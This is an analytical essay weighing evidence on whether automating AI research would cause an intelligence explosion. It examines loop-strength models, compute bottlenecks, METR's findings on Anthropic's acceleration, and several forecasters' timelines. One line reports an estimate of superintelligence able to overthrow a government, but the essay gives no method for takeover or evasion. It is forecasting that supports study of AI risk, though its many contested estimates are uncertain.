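Under Davidson and Houlden's central values, with a at 1 and returns to research at 2.4, the loop strength starts at 1.2. If σ is 0.8, b has fallen to 0.41 and the loop strength to just under 1 by the time labour has quadrupled. Research effort has not yet doubled at that point, although its ceiling is 16 times its starting level. With 900 times the starting labour, the loop strength is below 0.4. Full automation would still multiply research effort by about eight, an enormous change, but progress would slow down from there.

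Davidson had examined the problem in a research note for Forethought, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (April 2025). He thought σ was most likely between about 0.83 and 1, and that within this range compute would make little difference over the first 10- to 1,000-fold increase in labour. That seems too optimistic as a description of the formula. With 1,000 times the labour, effort rises about 10-fold if σ is 0.83 and about 32-fold if σ is 1. The exponent b is 0.2 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, a difference easily large enough to determine whether progress speeds up or slows down.

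In the note, Davidson estimated a 10 to 40% chance of a very large explosion despite compute bottlenecks, with effective training compute increasing at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. His case for the upper part of that range depends more on reasons to doubt that the formula fits AI research than on the formula itself.

### Estimates from factories

The note was a reply to an argument from Epoch AI. Nobody had a good estimate of σ for AI research, so Epoch AI used economists' estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity between labour and capital in American manufacturing. At that value, the ceiling on effort is between 5 and 6. Epoch AI thought this was low enough that a software explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson had heard of other estimates from about 0.45 to 0.87, which give ceilings from about 2 to 100.

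One objection is that such studies typically compare factories or years in which capital per worker differs by a factor of about two, so using them to predict the effect of a thousandfold increase in labour applies the formula far outside its tested range. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, whereas AI researchers could become smarter and faster as well. Forethought cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers to imagine that all their colleagues were as good as the best one. Their median guess was that AI progress would become six times as fast. If they were right, the ceiling could not be as low as 4, but eight guesses about a hypothetical company are weak evidence.

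Over longer periods, economists tend to find values of σ closer to 1, perhaps because firms reorganise production around whichever input is plentiful. A factory may need years to do this, but Davidson suggested that fast-thinking AI researchers might do it in days or weeks. That could be true of work that consists mostly of thinking, but researchers would also have to test new ways of doing AI research in experiments, and a shortage of chips would still delay those.

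Davidson also thought the ceilings themselves were too low. A ceiling of 6 means that an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers couldn't make AI software improve more than six times as fast as it did in 2025. He thought a ceiling below 10 was implausible because these researchers could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every part of the software. He may not have changed his mind much since, although his more recent phrase, "several times today's pace", sounds lower. If Anthropic's pace has already doubled, five times today's pace is ten times the old one.

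Davidson also replies that research needs experiments, and a company can run more of them on the same chips. If better methods halve the compute it takes to train a model of a given ability, the company can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. Labour and experiments then grow together, and b no longer has to fall.

Sceptics can answer that the experiments that matter are "near-frontier" ones, which are close in size to the company's largest training runs. Better methods don't let the company run more of these, because an experiment that uses a hundredth of the largest run's compute still uses a hundredth after both become more efficient. Forethought responds that the largest training runs had grown much faster than the world's stock of AI chips over the previous ten years. The world could therefore run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments, yet software progress had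 not slowed. This is a good argument against the strictest version of the objection, but it is less decisive than it looks, because the number of researchers was also growing quickly and larger training runs may have made each new method more valuable.

### What AI companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to replace the estimates from factories with one from AI companies. They first worked out what an explosion would require if AI could completely replace human researchers and compute stayed fixed. If σ is above 1, λ must be greater than β, so the benefit of extra effort must outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If σ equals 1, λ multiplied by labour's weight must be greater than β. If σ is below 1, β must be negative, meaning ideas get easier to find as software improves. Human researchers could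 then produce an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

They use "explosion" to mean growth that accelerates without end, whereas Davidson's version only has to last until superintelligence. If σ is 0.95, for example, the ceiling on effort is about 500,000. Acceleration would still stop well before effort reached that ceiling, but it might have lasted long enough to get to superintelligence.

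Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period, and the companies bought a lot more of it per employee, as we would expect if compute can easily replace labour. The estimate of σ was 2.58, which means that a 10% rise in the relative cost of labour went with about 28% more compute per employee. On this estimate, limited compute puts no ceiling on how much progress additional labour can produce.

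They then assumed that researchers need near-frontier experiments. These became more expensive even as each operation got cheaper, because the largest models grew so fast. The companies therefore appeared to be spending more and more on something they could not replace with labour, and the estimate of σ was −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On this estimate, extra labour is useless without more large experiments. The same 27 observations thus support either no important cap or the most extreme bottleneck, depending on what counts as an experiment.

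We can't tell from the data which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, a ratio of 9 instead of a third. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

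The later paper calls the earlier findings inconclusive. Anthropic's recent experience is some evidence against the second estimate, at least if AI labour caused much of the speed-up. The paper also quotes OpenAI as saying that the share of research compute "devoted to internal coding inference grew 100-fold" in the six months before July 2026, which is further evidence against that estimate. (Inference means running a finished model, in this case to write code.) AI workers and experiments need the same chips, so a company that thought more labour was useless would have no reason to give AI workers a larger share. But that share must have been at most 1% before it grew a hundredfold, so the experiments may not have lost much compute.

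Formal theory doesn't settle whether more labour helps when compute is limited. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for instance, models how AI takes over research tasks but leaves out experiment compute, so it cannot determine when a compute shortage would prevent an explosion. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* notes that experts "disagree wildly" about how much automated researchers would accelerate progress, and proposes experiments to resolve the disagreement.

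Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. That would be expensive, although AI could replace some of the human labour. A cheaper method is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, with twice as much compute, and with both. If doubling only the researchers would help almost as much as doubling both, compute is not much of a bottleneck at present. But managers have no experience of working with 900 times as much labour, so their answers may be a poor guide to research after full automation.

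### Methods that pay off only at large scale

If a company's largest training runs stopped growing, its researchers could also lose a source of algorithmic progress, because some methods are "scale-dependent", which means that their advantage over older methods increases with the size of the training run. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the transformer as its main example. In training runs of 10^15 operations, switching to the transformer from its predecessor, the LSTM, was equivalent to using about six times as much compute. At 10^17 operations, it was equivalent to using 28 times as much, and at the scale at which researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, an estimated 91 times.

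Other methods appear to offer no benefit until a model is large enough. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind published the "Chinchilla" rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more training data. In training runs of 10^20 operations, it performs about as well as the rule it replaced, but at the largest scales it reduces the compute needed by a factor of ten or more. Researchers whose biggest run used 10^20 operations would have had little reason to adopt it.

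A company whose training runs keep growing therefore gains from methods it has already found, and can also find new ones that would not have worked before. Forethought describes an estimate that better methods made training about 21,400 times as efficient from 2017 to 2025, given how much the largest runs actually grew. Had the runs stayed at 10^18 operations, the estimated gain would have been only 155-fold, with efficiency doubling about every 13 months instead of every 7. Most of that 155-fold gain came from the transformer, so progress at a fixed scale might be much slower still in a period without such a discovery.

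Scale also affects how easily researchers can recognise good ideas. A method that is a hundred times as efficient will stand out even if someone implements it badly, but a small advantage can be hard to distinguish from the effects of other differences between two training runs. This is a problem for automated research with fixed compute. In Davidson and Houlden's simulations, 30 AI systems replace each human researcher. If they share that researcher's chips equally, each has a thirtieth of the compute to test its ideas. They could take turns running larger experiments, but then most would be waiting. James Tillman and Davidson discuss the problem of small experiment budgets in Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026).

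Anthropic's speed-up cannot show how serious this is, because the company's training compute was still growing, though no faster than before. Davidson makes a similar point in both versions of his argument. METR's statement that it saw no significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months is only slight evidence against the worry, because it is about a company that can still expand its training runs. The revised version acknowledges that this evidence is slight.

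However, Davidson's 2025 estimate of loop strength already allowed for some of this scale dependence. He and Houlden cut the estimate from 3 to 1.7 because researchers would have no larger machines on which to discover new methods. That cut is nearly the same proportion as the slowdown from a doubling every 7 months to one every 13. Subtracting the whole effect of scale dependence from their final figure of 1.2 would therefore count much of it twice.

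Scale dependence could even make an explosion more likely. Today's largest training runs use hundreds of millions of times as many operations as the 10^18 in the estimate, and there may be many undiscovered methods that work at this scale. Forethought therefore thinks scale dependence can support either side of the argument. It is also uncertain how far scale dependence applies to post-training, which has produced much of the recent progress. Rewarding a model for correct answers does little if the model is too weak to produce any, which suggests that scale matters there too, but nobody has measured the effect as precisely as for the transformer.

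### Naam's sceptical case

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest essay on the economics blog Noahpinion, Naam (2026) argued that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who is usually optimistic about technology, expects very rapid AI progress even without an explosion. He admits that he could be wrong, because forecasters have often underestimated AI.

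Smith, the blog's owner, summarises the argument in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026). Diminishing returns mean that faster AI progress takes exponentially more compute and money. If a company needs ever more chips just to keep up its pace, it should slow down when its compute is fixed, however many AI researchers it has. Smith also describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit costs more than the last.

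These spending records are what one would expect if compute were essential, but also if it were merely a good buy. Companies have increased their staff, experiments and training runs together, while the price of an operation was falling. This history shows that progress has needed more inputs overall, but it is little evidence of what would happen if one input stopped growing and another increased a thousandfold. Whitfill and Wu's conflicting estimates show how hard it is to distinguish the two explanations for the spending.

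Naam published the essay on 27 September, almost six weeks before METR's assessment. He argued, among other things, that there was no sign yet of an acceleration, which now looks wrong, at least for Anthropic. His estimate of the loop's strength also fits poorly with METR's evidence. If the loop must become 5 to 10 times as strong to reach 1, its strength is now between 0.1 and 0.2. Once growth has settled, such a loop makes software improve only 11 to 25% faster, and overall progress at most 17% faster. METR's main figures imply that AI has sped up progress by about 70%, and even its lower estimate implies about 30%.

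Naam could reply that growth at Anthropic has not yet reached a steady rate and still reflects the one-off gain from automating code. But his estimate is low even compared with other cautious ones. The chart of the loop in his essay draws on a model by Cunningham and colleagues, whose rough figures imply a loop strength of a little under 0.6, or about 0.3 after allowing for scarce experiment compute.

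## Stage 3: how much capability research effort buys, and what caused the speed-up

The last link in the loop runs from research effort back to capability, measured by how many points a company gains on the index for a given amount of labour and experiment compute. Davidson now thinks this link is "a bit stronger" than he did before, because part of the recent speed-up seems to have come from progress getting easier rather than from more effort.

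In the first version, Davidson gave the example of reinforcement learning, the training by trial and reward that produced the first reasoning models. The revised version drops the example and cites METR's view that causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. Those causes are closer to the period in question, but Anthropic redacted the details, so outsiders can't tell whether they were a better training method, more staff or something else. One public clue is in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, done without significant help from the AI models of the time.

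### What reasoning models added

Epoch AI's figures of 14 points a year with reasoning models and 6 without are easier to compare because the two groups overlap in time. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from December 2024, scores about 143. GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model that OpenAI released two months later, scores about 138.

The faster pace also lasted. The best score rose from 137 in September 2024 to 150 in August 2025 and 162 in June 2026, just under 15 points a year in both periods. After a one-time jump, scores would have gone back to rising at the earlier, slower rate.

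This still doesn't show a rise in r, the measure of returns to research that Davidson's argument relies on. The odds of acceleration after full automation improve only if r is higher. In the growth equation, the pace of progress depends on a constant as well as on the exponents. A discovery like reinforcement learning might raise only the constant, so that each day of research achieves more. Progress would then be faster, but the odds of acceleration would stay the same, because the constant does not appear in the loop strength.

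Telling a larger constant from higher returns takes years of data. Suppose software has been tripling each year, β is 0.25, and a discovery doubles the constant. Software at first improves twice as fast. If effort keeps growing at its old rate, researchers use up the easy ideas sooner and the pace drifts back towards the old one. It is still about 1.6 times the old pace after one year and 1.3 times after three. Higher returns could sustain the faster pace permanently, and in the first year the two cases would look much the same in noisy benchmark scores.

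The industry's 21 months of steady gains are therefore evidence for higher returns, but only mild evidence, because companies were increasing their research effort throughout and AI was beginning to contribute some of that effort.

### One discovery or several

Reinforcement learning may have led to further discoveries. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, thinks the speed-up in the index probably came from models that use more compute while they answer, mostly by reasoning for longer. The earliest of these models benefited from longer reasoning only up to a limit set in training. If the longest chain of reasoning in training was 100,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), letting the model reason for a million tokens did not help.

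Some newer models keep improving well past the length they saw in training. Tillman calls this "compute extrapolation" and thinks AI companies began to master it only within the past year, perhaps only in some fields. It probably works best in areas such as mathematics, where a model can recognise that it is making progress. Tillman thinks it could have a larger effect than the original discovery.

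If so, reinforcement learning was the first of a series of advances, and a steady supply of advances is what we would expect if returns to research were high. However, these methods get better answers partly by using more compute on each one. If a company with a fixed stock of chips lets its AI researchers think ten times as long, it can run only a tenth as many. Its best score on the index would therefore rise by more than the amount of research it could do.

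It is also unclear what existing estimates of software progress measure. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions behind these estimates could change some of them by nearly a factor of ten. Much of the measured progress might come from better training data, or from a handful of methods that help more as training runs grow. Neither closely matches the growth equation's assumption that researchers keep finding new ideas, which get gradually harder to find. This evidence supports little more than the claim "a bit stronger".

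### Whether Anthropic was late to the same discovery

METR's baseline period already includes the arrival of reasoning models, so an industry-wide speed-up in 2024 can't explain why Anthropic sped up after October 2025. But the discovery behind those models might have reached Anthropic late. After METR's report came out, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024) argued this in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong. On this account, the industry's speed-up in 2024 was OpenAI's, since OpenAI's models had the best scores at the time and Anthropic's showed no such change. Anthropic's slope roughly doubled a year later, so each company sped up once, by about the same factor. Nobody credited coding agents with the first speed-up, because they were not yet good enough, and nostalgebraist asks why the second should have a different cause.

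Epoch AI's table of scores allows a rough check. From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic's best public score rose by about 13 points a year. From then to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it rose by about 22 points a year, or 1.7 times as fast. So the speed-up is visible from public models alone, as nostalgebraist says.

But Anthropic's pace of 13 points a year was already close to the industry's 14 with reasoning models, and about twice the pace of models without reasoning. If Anthropic had not yet had its share of the gain from reasoning, it should have been moving more slowly. The industry's best score also seems to have sped up a second time, rising from 162 in June to a record 174, set by Claude Fable 5.2 in November. At 14 points a year, it would have risen only about 6 points in those five months. Epoch AI refits the index, though, so scores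 published months apart may not be strictly comparable.

A related suggestion is that Anthropic was catching up. In May, Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, noted that Anthropic had been lagging on the index. A company that is behind can copy advances others have made, which is usually easier than making them. In September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about 3 points behind GPT-5. By the following June, Anthropic had gained 6 to 7 points more than its old pace would have produced, so closing the gap might explain nearly half of the extra gain. Catching up can't explain why Anthropic's scores kept climbing quickly after the gap had closed.

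Both suggestions matter to stage 3 because they would make Anthropic's speed-up weaker evidence of high returns to research. A forecaster who had already allowed for reinforcement learning after OpenAI's success in 2024 would have little reason to raise their estimate of those returns when Anthropic got the same benefit.

### Where a sceptic has to give way

Davidson argues that a speed-up at Anthropic makes an intelligence explosion more likely even if AI didn't cause it. If Anthropic is progressing faster and the cause isn't additional AI labour, the same research effort must be producing more capability than before. So someone who changes their mind less about stage 1 should change it more about stage 3, and a stronger link at either stage makes an explosion more likely.

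In the first version, Davidson presented this as unavoidable for anyone who accepts that progress is faster. The second version adds an exception: "unless non-AI inputs such as hiring or experiment compute also sped up significantly." This exception is large because research effort consists of labour and experiment compute. If Anthropic supplied much more of either without AI's help, effort would have risen and no link in the loop would need to be stronger.

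How much the exception helps a sceptic's case depends on how little they think AI has helped. Tadepalli doubts the 12-fold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in informal Slack polls, and finds even a 7-fold uplift implausible. Under Greenblatt's formula, a company whose researchers work seven times as fast because of AI would rather lose 91% of its experiment compute than its best models. OpenAI asked its own researchers how much of their team's compute they would sacrifice to keep such models, and the median answer was 30%, which implies an uplift of only about 1.3.

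That answer is for a different company, and it compares today's models with GPT-5.2 from December 2025, not with having no AI. But the comparison covers most of the period in which Anthropic sped up, so it gives some idea of how low a sceptic's estimate of the uplift might be. An uplift of 1.3 would make software progress about 1.16 times as fast, well short of the 2.5 times that a doubling of overall progress requires. To make up the difference, Anthropic would need about 5.6 times as much experiment compute as its earlier trend would have provided.

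That seems too much to come from experiment compute alone. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Even at 4x per year, an extra factor of 5.6 would take more than another year of growth. So Davidson's argument has force against someone who accepts the doubling and thinks AI has barely helped, but much less against Tadepalli, who thinks AI has helped a fair amount and that Anthropic also bought more compute for experiments.

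### Tadepalli's objection

On 28 November, ten days after Davidson's revision, Tadepalli argued that Anthropic had a strong incentive to increase its experiment compute in proportion to the uplift from AI. Similarly, if the chemists in the chemistry laboratory suddenly work twice as fast, their director has good reason to buy more benches, because a new bench will now be in use all the time.

Greenblatt's formula, with its exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for experiment compute, shows why the increase should be proportional. In it, the value of one more chip depends only on the ratio of labour to compute. If AI multiplies labour by K and compute stays the same, an extra chip becomes more valuable than it was. As long as chips cost the same as before, the company should keep buying them until it has restored the old ratio, which happens when it has K times as many. Software progress is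 then faster by a factor of

K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

AI labour contributes 55% of this increase (in logarithms, so that the two factors add up) and compute contributes 45%.

Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, reports that if METR's 80% includes the additional compute, AI labour accounts for 44% of the acceleration and experiment compute for 36%. The remaining 20% still has other causes.

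METR's published findings don't rule this out, because they exclude only faster growth in *training* compute. This matters because the final training run is a small part of the work. Denain and Wu at Epoch AI describe it as the last step in a long and expensive process, in which companies run experiments at various scales, generate synthetic data and train models they never release. According to Barlark, METR's only other statement on the subject is that it saw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months. Tadepalli agrees, but thinks this is because Anthropic can add more.

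Comments from Anthropic researchers give the idea some support. Barlark quotes one who said people could now "spam 10 ideas" and see which worked, and another who was held up by ideas and compute but no longer by code. Testing ten ideas at once requires compute to run them. These comments show that staff wanted more compute, but they don't show how much staff got.

If experiments used a fifth of Anthropic's compute, the company could have given them 2.5 times as much by raising their share to half. If they already used more than 40%, reallocation alone could not have provided that much, and Anthropic's total compute would have had to grow faster than before. Anthropic has started to report how it allocates compute, and figures going back to before October 2025 would come close to settling the dispute.

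### When METR's figure survives

The calculation assumes that each additional unit of compute costs the same as the last, which Tadepalli concedes is probably false. A company that wants more experiment compute has to buy chips in a tight market or take them from training or paying customers, and it will presumably give up its least valuable uses first. Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to supply them. If costs rise as a company expands, it will increase its compute less than proportionally, and AI labour will account for a larger share of the speed-up.

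The formula gives the split for different costs. The table keeps Tadepalli's assumption that labour and the extra compute together explain 80% of the acceleration.

| Cost of an extra unit each time experiment compute doubles | Due to AI labour | Due to experiment compute |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 44% | 36% |
| Rises 1.5-fold | 57% | 23% |
| Rises 2-fold | 62% | 18% |
| Rises 2.5-fold | 64% | 16% |

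Tadepalli's conclusion that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration is therefore fragile. If the research effort needed for each doubling is more than about 15% greater than for the last, AI's share is above half. But Barlark reports that, according to Tadepalli, the effort would have to rise about 2.5-fold with each doubling for AI's share to reach 80%. Even then, compute would have to account for all of the rest, leaving nothing for the other causes that METR thinks contributed in late 2025.

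METR's figure could also be right if Anthropic was slow to move compute into experiments. For AI to account for 80% of the speed-up, Anthropic would have to have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. In the formula, this would mean AI had multiplied labour by about 3.8 while experiment compute was only 1.5 times its trend. Tadepalli would be "shocked" if AI companies did not think hard about how to allocate compute every month. That is a fair point about their motives, but they often sign contracts for compute long in advance, and moving chips away from customers reduces revenue immediately.

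A formula that gave labour a much higher weight would also help METR's case. With weights of 0.9 for labour and 0.1 for compute, AI would still account for 72 of the 80 percentage points. Tadepalli considers this implausible because AI companies spend less on staff than on research compute, and a company should spend on each input roughly in proportion to what it contributes. If labour's weight were one third, in line with the estimate of salary costs that Cunningham and colleagues cite, AI's share would fall to 27%.

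Assuming that labour and compute are poor substitutes does not help METR either. Faster researchers would then achieve little without more experiments, so the company would be willing to pay even steeply rising prices for compute. In that case, on Tadepalli's figures, AI's share stays below 75% even if the cost rises fourfold with each doubling.

None of this shows that Anthropic bought the compute. Tadepalli argues from what a sensible company would have done, and the 36% comes from a formula, not from measurements of Anthropic's experiments. The argument is a good reason to think AI's direct contribution is below 80%, but it doesn't reliably show how far below.

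### What this does to Davidson's three stages

The objection weakens stage 1 most directly. If AI explains the whole doubling, Greenblatt's formula requires labour to have risen about 5.3-fold if experiment compute stayed on trend, but only 2.5-fold if compute rose in step with labour. Anthropic's models made about two years' worth of progress at the old rate in that time, or roughly 28 points at the industry's recent pace, so each point would have brought about 3% more labour instead of 6%. That may still be more than Davidson expected, but it is no longer startling. The lower figure also matches Kwa's central estimate for coding agents in the spring, whereas the higher figure requires something closer to what Anthropic's staff report.

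Davidson's small update on stage 2 largely disappears, because even someone who thinks each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute could expect progress to double when labour and compute increase together.

Tadepalli's objection fits the exception that Davidson allowed for in stage 3. The extra experiments were extra research effort, so less of the progress needs to be explained by higher returns. The objection might even count against stage 3. If Anthropic's staff are right that AI makes them at least ten times as productive, and the company increased its experiment compute to match, then research effort would be ten times its trend and Greenblatt's formula would predict software progress ten times as fast. Progress was only about 2.5 times as fast, so effort would be producing much less than the formula implies. Someone who believes both Tadepalli's argument and the staff's estimates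 should therefore think that stage 1 is very strong and stage 3 is weak.

### Compute that AI made worth buying

METR could reply that AI also caused the increase in compute. Anthropic would have had no reason to run so many more experiments if its researchers had still been writing all the code by hand, so without AI it would have had neither the extra labour nor the extra compute. Tadepalli offers this as a charitable reading of METR's 80%, and it seems right as an answer to what caused the acceleration.

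It is also a good enough answer for timelines. As long as Anthropic can keep buying chips, better models will keep making more experiments worthwhile, and research will reach full automation sooner.

The reply doesn't work for an intelligence explosion, because Davidson's test holds compute fixed, so a company would get only the part of the gain that comes from labour. In the example where labour and experiment compute both rise 2.5-fold, the increase in labour alone would have made software progress about 1.7 times as fast. Overall progress would have been about 1.4 times as fast, instead of twice as fast.

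Whether compute grows along with labour can decide whether progress accelerates at all. If compute always rises in proportion to labour, research effort does too, and the exponent b that links labour to effort is effectively 1. With compute fixed, Greenblatt's formula puts b at 0.55. In the earlier example, where each doubling of software doubles labour and r is 1.5, the loop strength is 1.5 in the first case and about 0.83 in the second. The same company could therefore speed up for years while it was buying chips and begin to slow down as soon as it stopped. Anyone who attributed all of the earlier speed-up to AI labour would badly overestimate the strength of the loop.

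Tadepalli also concludes that limits on research compute would restrain AI progress more than METR's 80% suggests. Such limits would have less effect if labour alone were driving the acceleration.

### If there is less to explain

All of these arguments assume that progress has become about twice as fast. The index may overstate the speed-up, and Davidson's argument about sceptics applies only to people who accept that there has been one. The table takes four of METR's estimates of the speed-up (its lowest, its highest, its preferred 1.9 and its all-developer 1.4) and shows how much labour uplift each would require if AI, together with any compute it prompted Anthropic to add, were the whole cause. The calculation uses Greenblatt's exponents and again assumes that better methods supplied two thirds of progress before the speed-up.

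| Measured acceleration | Uplift needed if experiment compute stays on trend | Uplift needed if it rises in step with labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 1.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 1.9 | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| 2.9 | 12 | 3.9 |

At 1.4, an uplift of 1.6 would be enough if compute kept up, and Greenblatt thought Anthropic already had almost exactly that uplift in April. Even the extreme sceptic, who puts the uplift at 1.3, could explain the acceleration if experiment compute were about twice its trend. Neither Greenblatt nor the sceptic would have to believe that any stage of the loop is stronger than they had thought.

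Davidson can reply that 1.4 isn't METR's preferred estimate, and that Anthropic's public models alone show an acceleration of about 1.7. But the public scores come from the same sort of benchmarks, so they would share any bias that comes from training models on similar tasks. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks with checkable answers, which make up most benchmarks. If Anthropic has become better at this kind of training, a given amount of research effort will produce more points, so stage 3 will look stronger. If some of those points reflect skill at tests more than skill at research, each point will also add less research labour, which weakens stage 1 by the same proportion. Loop strength is the product of the stages, so Anthropic's index score could rise twice as fast without its feedback loop getting any stronger.

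## How large the update is, and whether automated research leads to superintelligence

Davidson thinks METR's evidence makes it more likely that progress will accelerate after full automation, but says it "could still go either way". He gives no probability, though in 2025 figures he produced with Houlden implied a chance of about 60% that progress would accelerate, at least at first.

If METR's findings are twice as likely when the loop is strong enough to accelerate as when it is too weak, the starting estimate of 60% rises to 75%. If they are ten times as likely, it rises to 94%, which is too high to fit the verdict that things could go either way. The true factor can't be very large, because a loop that is too weak to accelerate can still double the pace of progress while compute is growing. The 60% also included accelerations that would soon end. Someone who started with a 40% chance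 of an acceleration that lasts until superintelligence would move to 57% if the findings were twice as likely in that case.

One of Davidson's reasons for caution was that many new methods may work only in ever larger training runs. He later concluded, on 26 November, that this probably wouldn't slow an explosion significantly. He guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months. Their largest training runs don't grow much in that time, so growth in scale would account for little of the progress they measure. These measurements are private, and Davidson asks the companies to publish the data.

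### What the AI Futures Project now expects

Davidson feels "less bullish" than the AI Futures Project seems to be. In their 10 November update, Lifland and colleagues forecast two milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, which arrives roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without any AI. This is close to full automation of AI research. The second is AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks and could do all white-collar work, which is close to superintelligence.

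In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had shortened only slightly. At the time, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. After METR's report, everyone in the group thought one would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They put the chance of reaching the second milestone before 2028 at 35 to 65%. They calculated that AI's contribution to the pace of progress was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the scenario that made the group well known.

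They used six methods to date the first milestone.

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in how much uplift each ECI point brings | July or December 2027 |
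| Use a toy model by Davidson | Some time in 2027, if there is an explosion |
| Keep only the simulations that match METR's findings | February 2027 |

The first four methods extend trends. The fourth assumes that the percentage by which each point on the index raises uplift will keep rising at the same rate. For example, a point might once have raised uplift by 5% and now raise it by 10%. With this method, the forecasters get December if staff report their uplift accurately, and July if AI gave no meaningful help a year ago and the whole speed-up has come since. The second method, which assumes exponential growth, gives the latest date. The forecasters think this assumption may be too cautious, but also that staff may overstate their uplift.

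The last method uses the group's own model, which simulates many futures with different settings. The forecasters kept only the runs in which AI progress was 1.7 times as fast in November 2026, and the median date in those runs was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later. In a typical run from the first set, the speed-up was below 1.2 in May and then climbed more steeply.

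Discarding runs that don't fit the evidence is a reasonable way to update a forecast. But under Kokotajlo's August settings, fewer than 4% of runs had reached a speed-up of 1.7, so the new forecast relies on outcomes that the model's makers had considered very unlikely. They found no firm explanation for the model's error. In the median remaining run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. That seems too high, because when METR's researchers tested public models in November, they judged that none of the evaluations the models designed were useful. Anthropic's internal models may be better.

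Most of the simpler methods give 2027, as the simulations do. But they aren't independent checks, because they all start from roughly the same year of rapid change, and several use figures that Anthropic's staff or models produced about their own work.

### Davidson's toy model and where he differs

Lifland and colleagues credit the fifth method to Davidson. It predicts superintelligence in about a year if there is a "software-only singularity", meaning an intelligence explosion with compute held fixed. AI would have to automate its own research first, so they infer that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive in 2027.

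This model assumes an explosion, so it can't be evidence that there will be one. It is useful for estimating how soon superintelligence would come if the loop were strong enough. Someone who gives an explosion a 50% chance can use the model's date for that half of their forecast, and needs another method for the rest.

Davidson supplied one of the group's methods but is less bullish than the group. He agrees that timelines have become much shorter and does not dispute the group's dates for a superhuman AI researcher, but he is more cautious about what happens after that milestone. Three of the group's six methods put it in the second half of 2027. If they are right, a chance of 35% or more that AI also overtakes experts at nearly everything by the end of that year implies that the remaining step would probably take only months. That is plausible if progress accelerates sharply after full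 automation, but Davidson thinks it may not.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". He thinks some people are overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as expected rather than possible. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, sees a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

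### If the acceleration compounds

The simplest argument for such short timelines is that better models will speed up researchers more and more, and faster researchers will produce better models sooner. Cotra considers this a reasonable default expectation. If the gains compound, an extrapolation that Cotra calls "naive" leads to superintelligence within a year, but it requires several assumptions.

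The argument depends on METR being right that AI is the main reason for the faster pace, and on labour uplift continuing to grow very quickly. If better methods supplied two thirds of progress before the speed-up, they would have to improve 5.5 times as fast as they used to for Anthropic to double its pace again, to four times the old rate. With Cotra's equal weights for labour and compute, that takes about 30 times the labour. Ideas also get harder to find. If the allowance for this stays in proportion to the one in Cotra's current uplift estimate of ten, the uplift would have to reach about 50, which means each researcher doing nearly a year's work every week.

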